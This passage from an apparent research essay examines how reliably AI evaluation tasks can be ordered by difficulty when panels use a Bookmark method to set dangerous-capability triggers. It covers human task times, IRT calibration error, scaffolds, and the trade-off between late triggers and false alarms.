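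Averaging only the successful attempts causes another error. A task that everyone finishes in an hour ranks the same as one that a quarter of people finish in an hour and the rest never finish. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that isn't evidence that the order of tasks is stable.

The times are least certain for the long tasks that a trigger would depend on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and has to guess their times more often. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

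METR has since added tasks that it expects to take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are nevertheless getting harder to measure. The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

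Ordering tasks by human time could misrank them for models with weak judgment. If a person can design a useful evaluation faster than they can write a large program, the evaluation ranks as easier, even if models write the program easily and fail at the evaluation. Choosing a target for an attack, or working out why an experiment failed, may be more like designing the evaluation.

Recorded times are scarcer for offensive cybersecurity. CyBench lists how long the first team took to solve each challenge in a competition. These are the fastest times rather than typical ones, and team members may have worked in parallel. In 2025, an early application of METR's method to this field covered 552 tasks, but only the 40 from CyBench had recorded times. The rest had estimates, mostly made with a language model's help.

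The best models in that work had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, roughly a tenth of the horizon METR had found on software tasks. Some of the gap may come from the speed of elite teams and from errors in the estimates. If part of the gap is real, a booklet that ordered software and cyber tasks together by human time would put the cyber tasks too early.

### Whether AI difficulty follows human time

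Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested the link between human time and AI difficulty in *BRIDGE*. They fitted one two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified, CyBench, GDPval (a set of professional work tasks) and a set of machine-learning competitions. They then fitted a straight line relating the estimated difficulties of 170 METR tasks to the logarithm of their human times. The line explained 81% of the variation (r = 0.90). Human time rose by a factor of 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty.

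The model list has 167 entries, but most are coding agents with results only on SWE-bench Verified. Only 14 have results on METR's tasks and 9 on CyBench. GPT-4o is the only model with both, so the position of the CyBench tasks on the common scale depends heavily on indirect links through SWE-bench.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times for CyBench from the tasks' estimated difficulties. The predictions had an R² of 0.45 with the recorded times, and 92.3% were between half and double the recorded time. R² depends on the range of times, so the lower value does not prove that human time is a worse guide in cybersecurity. If times in one suite vary half as widely as in another, the same scatter around the line lowers an R² of 0.81 to 0.52.

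The comparison left out every CyBench task that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for such tasks are unreliable. That is reasonable for predicting human times, but a trigger set in advance would depend on those tasks. Leaving them out also removes what would be the strongest counterexamples to ordering tasks by human time, such as a challenge that people solve in ten minutes and no model solves.

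A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 METR tasks and 26 models. AI difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. The straight line still fits well overall because METR's tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours.

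Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks must follow the line either. If the curve has another flat stretch around the bookmark, human time will do little to predict which of those tasks are harder for AI. They also cite work in which human time poorly predicted AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

They also found that human time leaves out much of what determines whether a model succeeds. When a model attempted a METR task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the model and the human time, the figure would have been about 60%. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and some models may be unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

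### What scatter does to neighbouring tasks

A hypothetical booklet has 40 tasks that take people from 5 minutes to 9 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each task takes about 1.13 times as long as the one before, so a 60-minute task is followed by a 68-minute task. The table gives the chance that the longer of two tasks is easier for AI, if AI difficulty follows a straight line with normally distributed scatter.

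| Time of the longer task | Wrong order, R² = 0.81 | Wrong order, R² = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times the shorter (neighbours) | 45% | 48% |
| 2 times | 23% | 37% |
| 4 times | 7% | 26% |
| 16 times | 0.2% | 10% |

Human time predicts which of two neighbouring tasks is harder little better than chance. With an R² of 0.81, it could be used to sort tasks into broad bands whose typical times differ by a factor of four or more. With an R² of 0.45, even those bands would overlap a lot.

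A panel could avoid relying on a single task by choosing a task length, such as eight hours, and reading the matching ability off the fitted line. Because the line is fitted to many tasks, an error in one task's difficulty would hardly affect the cut score. But the trigger would then be based on typical eight-hour tasks, and the dangerous task the panel had in mind might be much easier for AI than its length suggests.

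The response probability also affects the order. The BRIDGE line relates human time to the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. The average discrimination was 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's. At a response probability of 10%, a typical GDPval task would therefore have the same location as a METR task that takes humans about a third as long.

### Why random deletion is a mild test

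BRIDGE could still help if its difficulty estimates were stable enough to order tasks directly from incomplete results. The response matrix was only 51% full, so Liu and colleagues randomly deleted more entries, refitted the model and compared the new estimates with the originals.

| Results deleted | Matrix still filled | Rank correlation, difficulties | Rank correlation, abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
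| 10% | 45% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 15% | 0.942 | 0.980 |

This shows that missing results don't change the fit much. It is weaker evidence about how the fit performs with a small sample of systems, because the two sets of estimates share some of their errors, as in Sun and colleagues' recalibrations. Suites also differ widely in how many results each task has, which the average doesn't show. A SWE-bench Verified task has results from about 155 entries and keeps about 47 of them after 70% are deleted, while a CyBench task keeps about three.

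Random deletion also leaves every kind of model in the sample. Suppose only the three newest of 30 models solve a task. If an analyst deletes 70% of the results at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the three successes remains. If the analyst removes the newest generation instead, all three are lost and the task has no finite difficulty estimate.

Removing whole models would show whether a few of them determine the order. Removing a generation would show whether an order based on older models' results holds for newer ones, as a trigger requires. If a new training method makes some tasks much easier, deleting results at random does not reveal the change in order, because old and new models stay in roughly their original proportions and the average order barely changes.

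### Difficulty estimated from the models under study

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is circular to estimate task difficulty from the same models whose progress is being measured. Suppose new models make up half of the calibration sample and gain an extra logit on only the hardest tasks. The estimated difficulty of those tasks then falls by about half a logit, so part of the models' uneven progress looks like a property of the tasks. Difficulty labels that people assigned beforehand are not affected by the models' results.

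Meng and colleagues used such labels to test whether progress has shifted towards harder tasks. They compared models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In METR's data, the trend in success rates changed most for the longer tasks. The table gives the annual rise in success rates, in percentage points, and the rise that a Rasch model with one growing ability would predict for the later period.

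| Human time | Before | After | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Most of the apparent shift can be explained without any change in the relative difficulty of tasks. Success rates rise fastest when they are near 50%, and as models improve, longer tasks reach that point. Success rates on the longest tasks rose faster than the Rasch model predicted, but newer models also had newer scaffolds, so we can't tell from the data which caused the extra improvement.

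Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, where models write programs without a scaffold and problems have human labels of easy, medium or hard. They estimated the abilities of 66 models from the easy and medium problems, then used those estimates to predict performance on the hard ones. Newer models did better than predicted by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. The 95% interval was 0.16 to 0.67 when they resampled the problems, but it included zero when they resampled the 11 model families. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduced the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, both before a small correction for bias.

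The estimated gain also assumes that hard problems discriminate as strongly as the others. It would fall to zero if they discriminated about 22% more strongly, but Meng and colleagues estimate that they discriminate less, which would make the gain larger.

A shift of 0.40 logits is modest for a booklet. The overall success rates on medium and hard problems were 45% and 18%, a gap of about 1.3 logits, so the two groups would keep their order. In a 40-task booklet with neighbouring tasks 0.09 logits apart, the same shift would move a task by about four pages.

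The human labels revealed this uneven progress, but they could not show in advance that it would be small. A task order set without using AI results is independent of the models, and only the models' results can show whether it applies to them.

### Predicting difficulty from the task's text

If nobody has timed a task, an evaluator can try to predict its difficulty from its content. Truong and colleagues did this for benchmark questions in 2025 by training a model on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Agent tasks are harder to judge from their content because much of the difficulty may appear only once a system starts work.

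Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested difficulty predictions on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, including CyBench. They first estimated each task's difficulty with a Rasch model fitted to the results of 497 combinations of model and scaffold. Then they asked a language model to reason about each task without attempting it. Their predictor used embeddings of that reasoning, measures of other models' uncertainty about each next word in it, and simple features such as the task's length.

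| Information used | Rank correlation, known benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything combined | 0.40 | 0.23 |

For known benchmarks, the predictor had learned from other tasks in the same suite. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, the predictions put 68% of task pairs from known benchmarks in the right order. For new benchmarks, the best method ordered 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

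Krsteski and Meyer also explain why earlier predictions can look better than they are. Ge and colleagues also predicted difficulty from the features of coding tasks, and again measured how often a successful attempt outranked a failed one. Predictions can score higher on that measure by accounting for which systems are strong, even if they don't order the tasks any better. On Krsteski and Meyer's data, the score was 0.715 when every task had the same predicted difficulty, compared with 0.937 for the difficulties fitted to the results. A Bookmark panel should therefore ask for the share of task pairs that the predictions put in the right order.

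The predictions may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. If systems fail a task far more often than predicted from its text, the instructions or the scoring may be wrong. Krsteski and Meyer give the example of a SWE-bench task that was 1.4 standard deviations harder than predicted, which an OpenAI audit had already flagged for missing information. One example does not establish how reliable the method is, but the method could help evaluators decide which of the hardest tasks to inspect first.

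### How much an outside order adds

Human times and text predictions can be compared with AI results by converting their correlations with difficulty into standard errors:

standard error = spread of difficulties × √(1 − r²) / r

Here r is the correlation and the spread is the standard deviation of the true difficulties. The table uses a spread of 1.77 logits, as in the earlier example of 50 tasks, and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. The last two columns show how many independent systems, with one attempt each, would provide the same information.

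| Source of the order | Correlation | Standard error (logits) | Systems, p = 50% | Systems, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time, as on METR's tasks | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Human time, as on CyBench | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Text, known benchmarks | 0.40 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Text, new benchmark | 0.23 | 7.7 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

By this estimate, a text prediction for a new suite gives less information about a task's difficulty than one attempt by one system. Human time gives much more. If 30 systems each have a 10% chance of solving a task, adding a human time as informative as METR's would reduce the standard error from 0.61 to 0.50 logits. The METR row probably overstates the benefit for a hazard suite, whose tasks are likely to cover a narrower range of times.

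Human time is therefore best used as a prior for each task's difficulty, which AI results then adjust. Those results would largely determine the place of a task that many systems have attempted with mixed success, while human time would largely determine the place of a task that none has solved. A panel could still put a bookmark among the unsolved tasks, but it would be assuming that AI difficulty keeps rising with human time beyond the hardest tasks that any system has completed.

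## How an uncertain order changes when a trigger fires

In an example with invented numbers, a panel places its bookmark just after a task with an estimated difficulty of 1.0 logits. At a response probability of two thirds, the cut score is 1.69. The difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.45, about what you would get from testing 30 independent systems if a fifth of them solved the task. An evaluator then measures a new system's ability at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2.

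The system is 0.19 logits short of the cut. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.45² + 0.2²) = 0.49

so there is about a 35% chance that the system is truly over the line, assuming the evaluator knows nothing else about it. A better scaffold that adds 0.5 logits on every task raises the chance to about 74%. The trigger would stay silent in the basic scaffold and fire in the better one, and either decision could easily be wrong.

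| | Chance of being over the line, basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35% | 74% |
| System's standard error halved to 0.1 | 34% | 75% |
| Cut score known exactly | 17% | 94% |

Testing the system for longer hardly helps, because the marked task accounts for five sixths of the variance. Calibration error matters much less in human testing. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) examines 889 datasets with a median of 909 respondents. Where it measured the effect directly, including calibration error typically raised the standard error of a test's reliability by 6%, whereas in the AI example it more than doubles the standard error of the gap.

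### What more panelists can and cannot fix

The marked task may be in the wrong place. If chance made it look 0.45 logits harder than it is, the cut score is 0.45 logits too high for every system the evaluator later compares with it. More panelists would not correct this error, because they would all be marking the same task. If individual bookmarks have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the average of 20 panelists has a standard error of 0.09, which brings the cut score's total standard error to 0.46. With 80 panelists, the total would still be 0.45.

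Swapped neighbours cause a different error, because they change the order in which panelists read the tasks. For example, five tasks might have true difficulties of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 logits, and the borderline system should reach a two-thirds success rate on only the first three. If a few lucky successes give the 1.3 task an estimate of 0.6, it appears on page 2. A panelist who judges every task correctly stops there, and the cut score becomes 1.09 instead of 1.69. With standard errors of 0.45, two tasks 0.6 logits apart are ordered wrongly 17% of the time. An easy task placed too late usually does less harm, because the panelist has already stopped before reaching it. Swaps therefore tend to make the trigger fire too early. Averaging the panelists' cut scores helps if some stop at the misplaced task and others read past it, but not if they all stop there.

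The whole scale can also shift when new systems join the sample. The Rasch model determines only the distances between positions, so the analyst has to choose a zero. Suppose the analyst sets zero at the sample's average ability, and the sample starts with 30 systems. Adding ten systems that average 2 logits raises the average by half a logit, so a refit lowers the marked task's difficulty from 1 to 0.5 and should lower the cut from 1.69 to 1.19. If the policy still uses 1.69, the trigger fires half a logit late, an error that panelists can't influence and that occurs even though the tasks stay in the same order.

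Analysts prevent such shifts by linking the old and new scales through anchors, which are tasks or systems that appear in both. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchor items with more responses, and repeats the linking with many plausible sets of item properties so that the final estimates include the link's uncertainty. Individual anchors can drift as long as the group holds steady. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead anchors its scale to a model by setting GPT-4o's ability at zero. GPT-4o has scores on 17 of the paper's 40 benchmark items, spread over 2024 to 2026. Old tasks make poor anchors once every new system solves them, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use an old model as the anchor if they kept access to it and its scaffold.

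Error from the panel may be larger than usually estimated. Fitzpatrick (2017), in *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies*, modelled variation both within and between groups of panelists. The resulting standard errors tended to be larger than traditional ones, and in simulations the intervals were more likely to contain the true cut score. *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* describes a panel whose uncertainty grew from round to round for the highest of three cut scores, at the end of the scale where a capability trigger would also lie, but hardly changed for the other two.

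Averaging can reduce calibration error if panelists mark different tasks. An evaluator could give four groups booklets with no tasks in common and average the four cut scores. If the errors were independent, the standard error from calibration would fall from 0.45 to 0.23. But the booklets would need to be similar in difficulty. In *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, content experts set systematically different cut scores when their booklets differed in difficulty, although the cut score should not depend on the booklet. *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* reports a similar failure, in which experts randomly assigned to response probabilities of 0.67 and 0.80 set substantially different cut scores.

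### Checks before a panel uses the booklet

*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) describes how to test a standard-setting method with simulated panelists before relying on it. The analyst chooses the cut score the panelists intend to set, has them follow the procedure, and checks how closely the result matches. Wyse traces bias to inconsistent panelists and to gaps in the scale where the booklet has no item. In data from a 2005 pilot of a US national mathematics test, bias could greatly change the share of students above an individual panelist's cut score. For the panel as a whole, the effect was mostly small, except at the lower cut scores.

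The five-item booklet used earlier has a gap between pages 3 and 4. A panel with a borderline ability of 1.6 in mind must place its bookmark in front of page 4, so the cut becomes page 3's location of 0.89, which is 0.71 too low. Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark may miss an improvement that affects only a range of difficulty no wider than its largest gap, however often the evaluator repeats the test. They also rewrote questions to fill the gaps. Adding three questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

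Wyse's framework assumes that the test data fit an IRT model. For AI tasks, the simulation should also add realistic errors to the difficulties before the simulated panelists see the booklet. The evaluator can estimate those errors by refitting the real results in several ways.

| Check | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|
| Resample whole model families | The cut depends on which developers happen to be in the sample |
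| Hold out the newest generation | The order held for older models but fails for newer ones |
| Swap scaffolds and budgets | A tool or token limit moves the marked task relative to the others |
| Refit with more than one ability | Specialists and generalists reach the mark at different overall levels |

After each refit, the evaluator links the new scale to the old one and records how far the marked task's location has moved, how many tasks have crossed the bookmark, and which existing systems have crossed it. A rank correlation alone can miss all of these changes. *RIDE* (2025) added two weaker models to a calibration of 2,000 mathematics questions on 35 models, and the old and new difficulties had a rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation would have been the same if every difficulty had also risen by a full logit.

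*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives a real example, using the results of 122 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the paper left out the models of each of 17 developers in turn, the questions' difficulties had an average correlation of 0.999 with those from the full sample. But the average standard error of a question's success rate was 7 percentage points. That is about 0.3 logits at a success rate of 50%, and about 0.45 at 20%, as much as in the trigger example. Some of this error comes from the whole scale shifting, since removing a strong developer's models lowers success rates across all the questions.

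The same data show why whole families should be the unit. Resampling single models gave a standard error of 5 points with samples of 72 models, or about 4 points with 122. Treating developers as the unit therefore raises the error by roughly 80%, though the paper presents its developer figures only as descriptive summaries.

The evaluator can hold out the newest generation of systems, set the cut with the older ones, and then check where the newer systems' results place the same task. If only the newest systems solve the marked task, the evaluator learns instead that the cut rests entirely on those few systems.

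The scaffold check depends only on how much more the scaffold helps with the marked task than with the average task. If a new scaffold makes the average task 0.5 logits easier and the marked task 1.2 logits easier, the marked task's location is 0.7 logits lower for systems that use it. The evaluator should make the same comparison to check the effect of a larger budget.

Refitting with two abilities can reveal that a single cut score does not mean the same thing for generalists and specialists. Suppose the panel marks programming task A from the earlier example, which has a weight of 1.5 for programming, 0.3 for laboratory knowledge and an overall difficulty of 1. A generalist has a two-thirds chance of success when both abilities are 0.94. A programming specialist with no advantage in laboratory knowledge reaches the same chance with an average ability of only 0.56, while a laboratory specialist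 with a programming ability of zero would need an average of 2.8.

Refits with more parameters need some protection against chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and chose the 25 most discriminating questions from one half. On one safety benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. With priors, they kept 68%. If a marked task's discrimination fell from 2 to 0.56, which is 28% of 2, and its difficulty stayed the same, its location at two thirds would rise by 0.9 logits. An evaluator who fitted the model without priors could mistake this instability for evidence of a second ability.

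In *Application of the Bookmark method*, Li and Wu (2022) used generalizability theory, which divides error among its sources, to study how panelists and rounds affected two cut scores on a Chinese mathematics test. A similar study for AI could add model families, scaffolds and budgets as sources of error, which would show where more testing would reduce it most.

### Designs that ask less of the order

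Sorting the tasks into bands and having the panel choose a band makes the cut score depend less on a single task. If ten tasks have an average location of 1.69 and each has an independent standard error of 0.45, the standard error of the average is 0.14. The new system's chance of being over the line becomes 22% in the basic scaffold and 90% in the better one, close to the figures for a cut score known exactly. The gain is smaller if the same models are unusually good or bad at the whole band. With a correlation of 0.2 between the tasks' errors, the standard error of the average is 0.24.

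*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* supports this approach in general terms. It accepts scales as simple as easy, medium and hard if their relation to the threshold is clear, but notes that more specific scales usually give better data. It also recommends using enough similar tasks that luck on one does not decide the result.

Bands still need a rough order. If a band is 1.2 logits wide and a task's standard error is 0.45 logits, even a task at the band's centre has an 18% chance of being placed in the wrong band. A wide band cannot show that a danger begins halfway through it. The band's average would also hide the danger if a system solved the one task that matters most but failed the rest.

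Tasks that need different abilities can go in separate booklets. One panel might set the cut for programming tasks and another for laboratory tasks, with a rule for combining the results. If an attack needs every ability, the trigger should fire only when a system passes every cut. If there are several independent routes to the same harm, passing any one cut should be enough. If one ability can make up for another, the evaluator needs a weighted sum, and someone has to justify the weights.

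Measurement error affects these rules in opposite directions. The table shows how often the trigger fires for a system exactly on the line in every booklet, if the errors are independent.

| Number of booklets | Must pass all | Must pass any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

A rule that requires every ability therefore tends to fire late, and a rule that requires only one tends to produce false alarms. With two booklets and a standard error of 0.49 on each comparison, lowering both cuts by 0.27 logits would return the first rule's chance of firing to 50%.

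Splitting the tasks into booklets also leaves less data for each estimate. If an evaluator divides 40 tasks equally between two booklets, the standard error of each ability rises from 0.2 to about 0.28, and the gaps between neighbouring tasks roughly double. If the evaluator can afford to run only half the systems on each booklet, the marked task's standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.64. Short tests can work once a large calibration exists. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered their three abilities with three 25-question tests, but they had results from well over a hundred models. Each booklet also needs its own panel of specialists, and tasks that combine abilities, which are often the most realistic ones, don't fit in any single booklet.

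A third design needs no order and uses total scores on a fixed set of tasks to "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence against expert-level ability. The 60% threshold is based on the scores of science and engineering undergraduates. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the capability is present, and further testing is needed.

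In this example, answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a system that fails the test is unlikely to manage the laboratory work, but one that passes might still fail at it. Using a total score avoids the problem of neighbouring tasks, but the panel still has to defend the number it chooses, and changing the mix of tasks changes what that number means.

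Chance also affects the score. On a 48-question test, a system with a true success rate of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five if each question were an independent draw. The design's bigger weakness is that the test can no longer rule anything out once every new system scores above the line. Evaluators are then left with the harder tasks whose order is least certain.

The same idea works with a bookmark. In the trigger example, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence in each direction could rule the capability out below 0.88 logits and rule it in above 2.50. The new system falls between these limits in either scaffold, so the evaluator would test further. The middle zone is inconveniently wide because 30 systems provide little information about one hard task.

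### Late triggers, false alarms and the safety margin

A late trigger leaves a dangerous system without the promised safeguards. But according to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, an evaluation that is too strict restricts useful models and may lose people's trust, so that they ignore it when the danger is real. A public consultation reported by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, drew a similar comment about thresholds based on computing power. A threshold set too low subjects too many models to extra scrutiny, and one set too high becomes "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

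Errors in logits can be converted into time. Suppose a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 logits each time the time a task takes humans doubles, as in the earlier time-horizon example, and that time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026. Systems then gain about 0.13 logits a month, so a cut that is 0.45 logits too high delays the trigger by about three and a half months. Faster progress would shorten the delay but also leave developers less time to prepare safeguards.

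A safety margin lowers the line at which the trigger fires. To set the margin, someone must decide how much worse a late trigger is than a false alarm. If a late trigger is nine times as bad, the trigger should fire whenever the chance that the system is over the true line is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The margin is then 1.28 standard errors, or 0.63 logits in the example. The table gives the results for other ratios.

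| Harm of a late trigger relative to a false alarm | Trigger fires at a measured ability of | Chance of missing a system exactly at the true cut | Chance of a false alarm for a system one logit short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 25% | 9% |
| 9 | 1.06 | 10% | 23% |
| 19 | 0.88 | 5% | 35% |

The new system, measured at 1.5, would set off the trigger at every ratio in the table except the first. The error in the cut is the same for every system, so testing a series of models does not average it out. If the panel's marked task happens to set the cut too high or too low, the result could be a whole series of late triggers or false alarms.

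Examiners already adjust cut scores in a similar way. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, a simulation study of the Korean medical licensing examination, discusses lowering the cut score by one standard error of the panel's judgments or one standard error of measurement. Neither adjustment accounts for calibration error. In the trigger example, lowering the line by one standard error (0.49) would imply that a late trigger is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

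The ratio is a value judgment, and a developer with a product to release has an interest in choosing a low one. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts disagreed that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They also generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty. An outside body could set the ratio before testing begins, and the measured error would then determine the margin.

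That error should come from the checks on the booklet. Suppose resampling model families gives a standard error of 0.6 for the marked task's location, and the location varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 0.4. Combined with the system's own error of 0.2, the total is 0.75, and at a ratio of nine the margin grows from 0.63 to 0.96 logits. In the earlier 40-task booklet, where neighbouring tasks are about 0.09 logits apart, this margin would cover about eleven pages, so the panel's choice between two neighbouring pages would hardly matter.

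If evaluators expect users to find scaffolds worth 0.5 logits more than the ones used in testing, they should lower the line by another 0.5 logits, on top of the margin for random error. Better calibration reduces only the margin for random error. In the original example, using 120 independent systems instead of 30 would cut that margin from 0.63 to 0.39 logits at a ratio of nine. Developers who want fewer false alarms therefore have a reason to share their task results.
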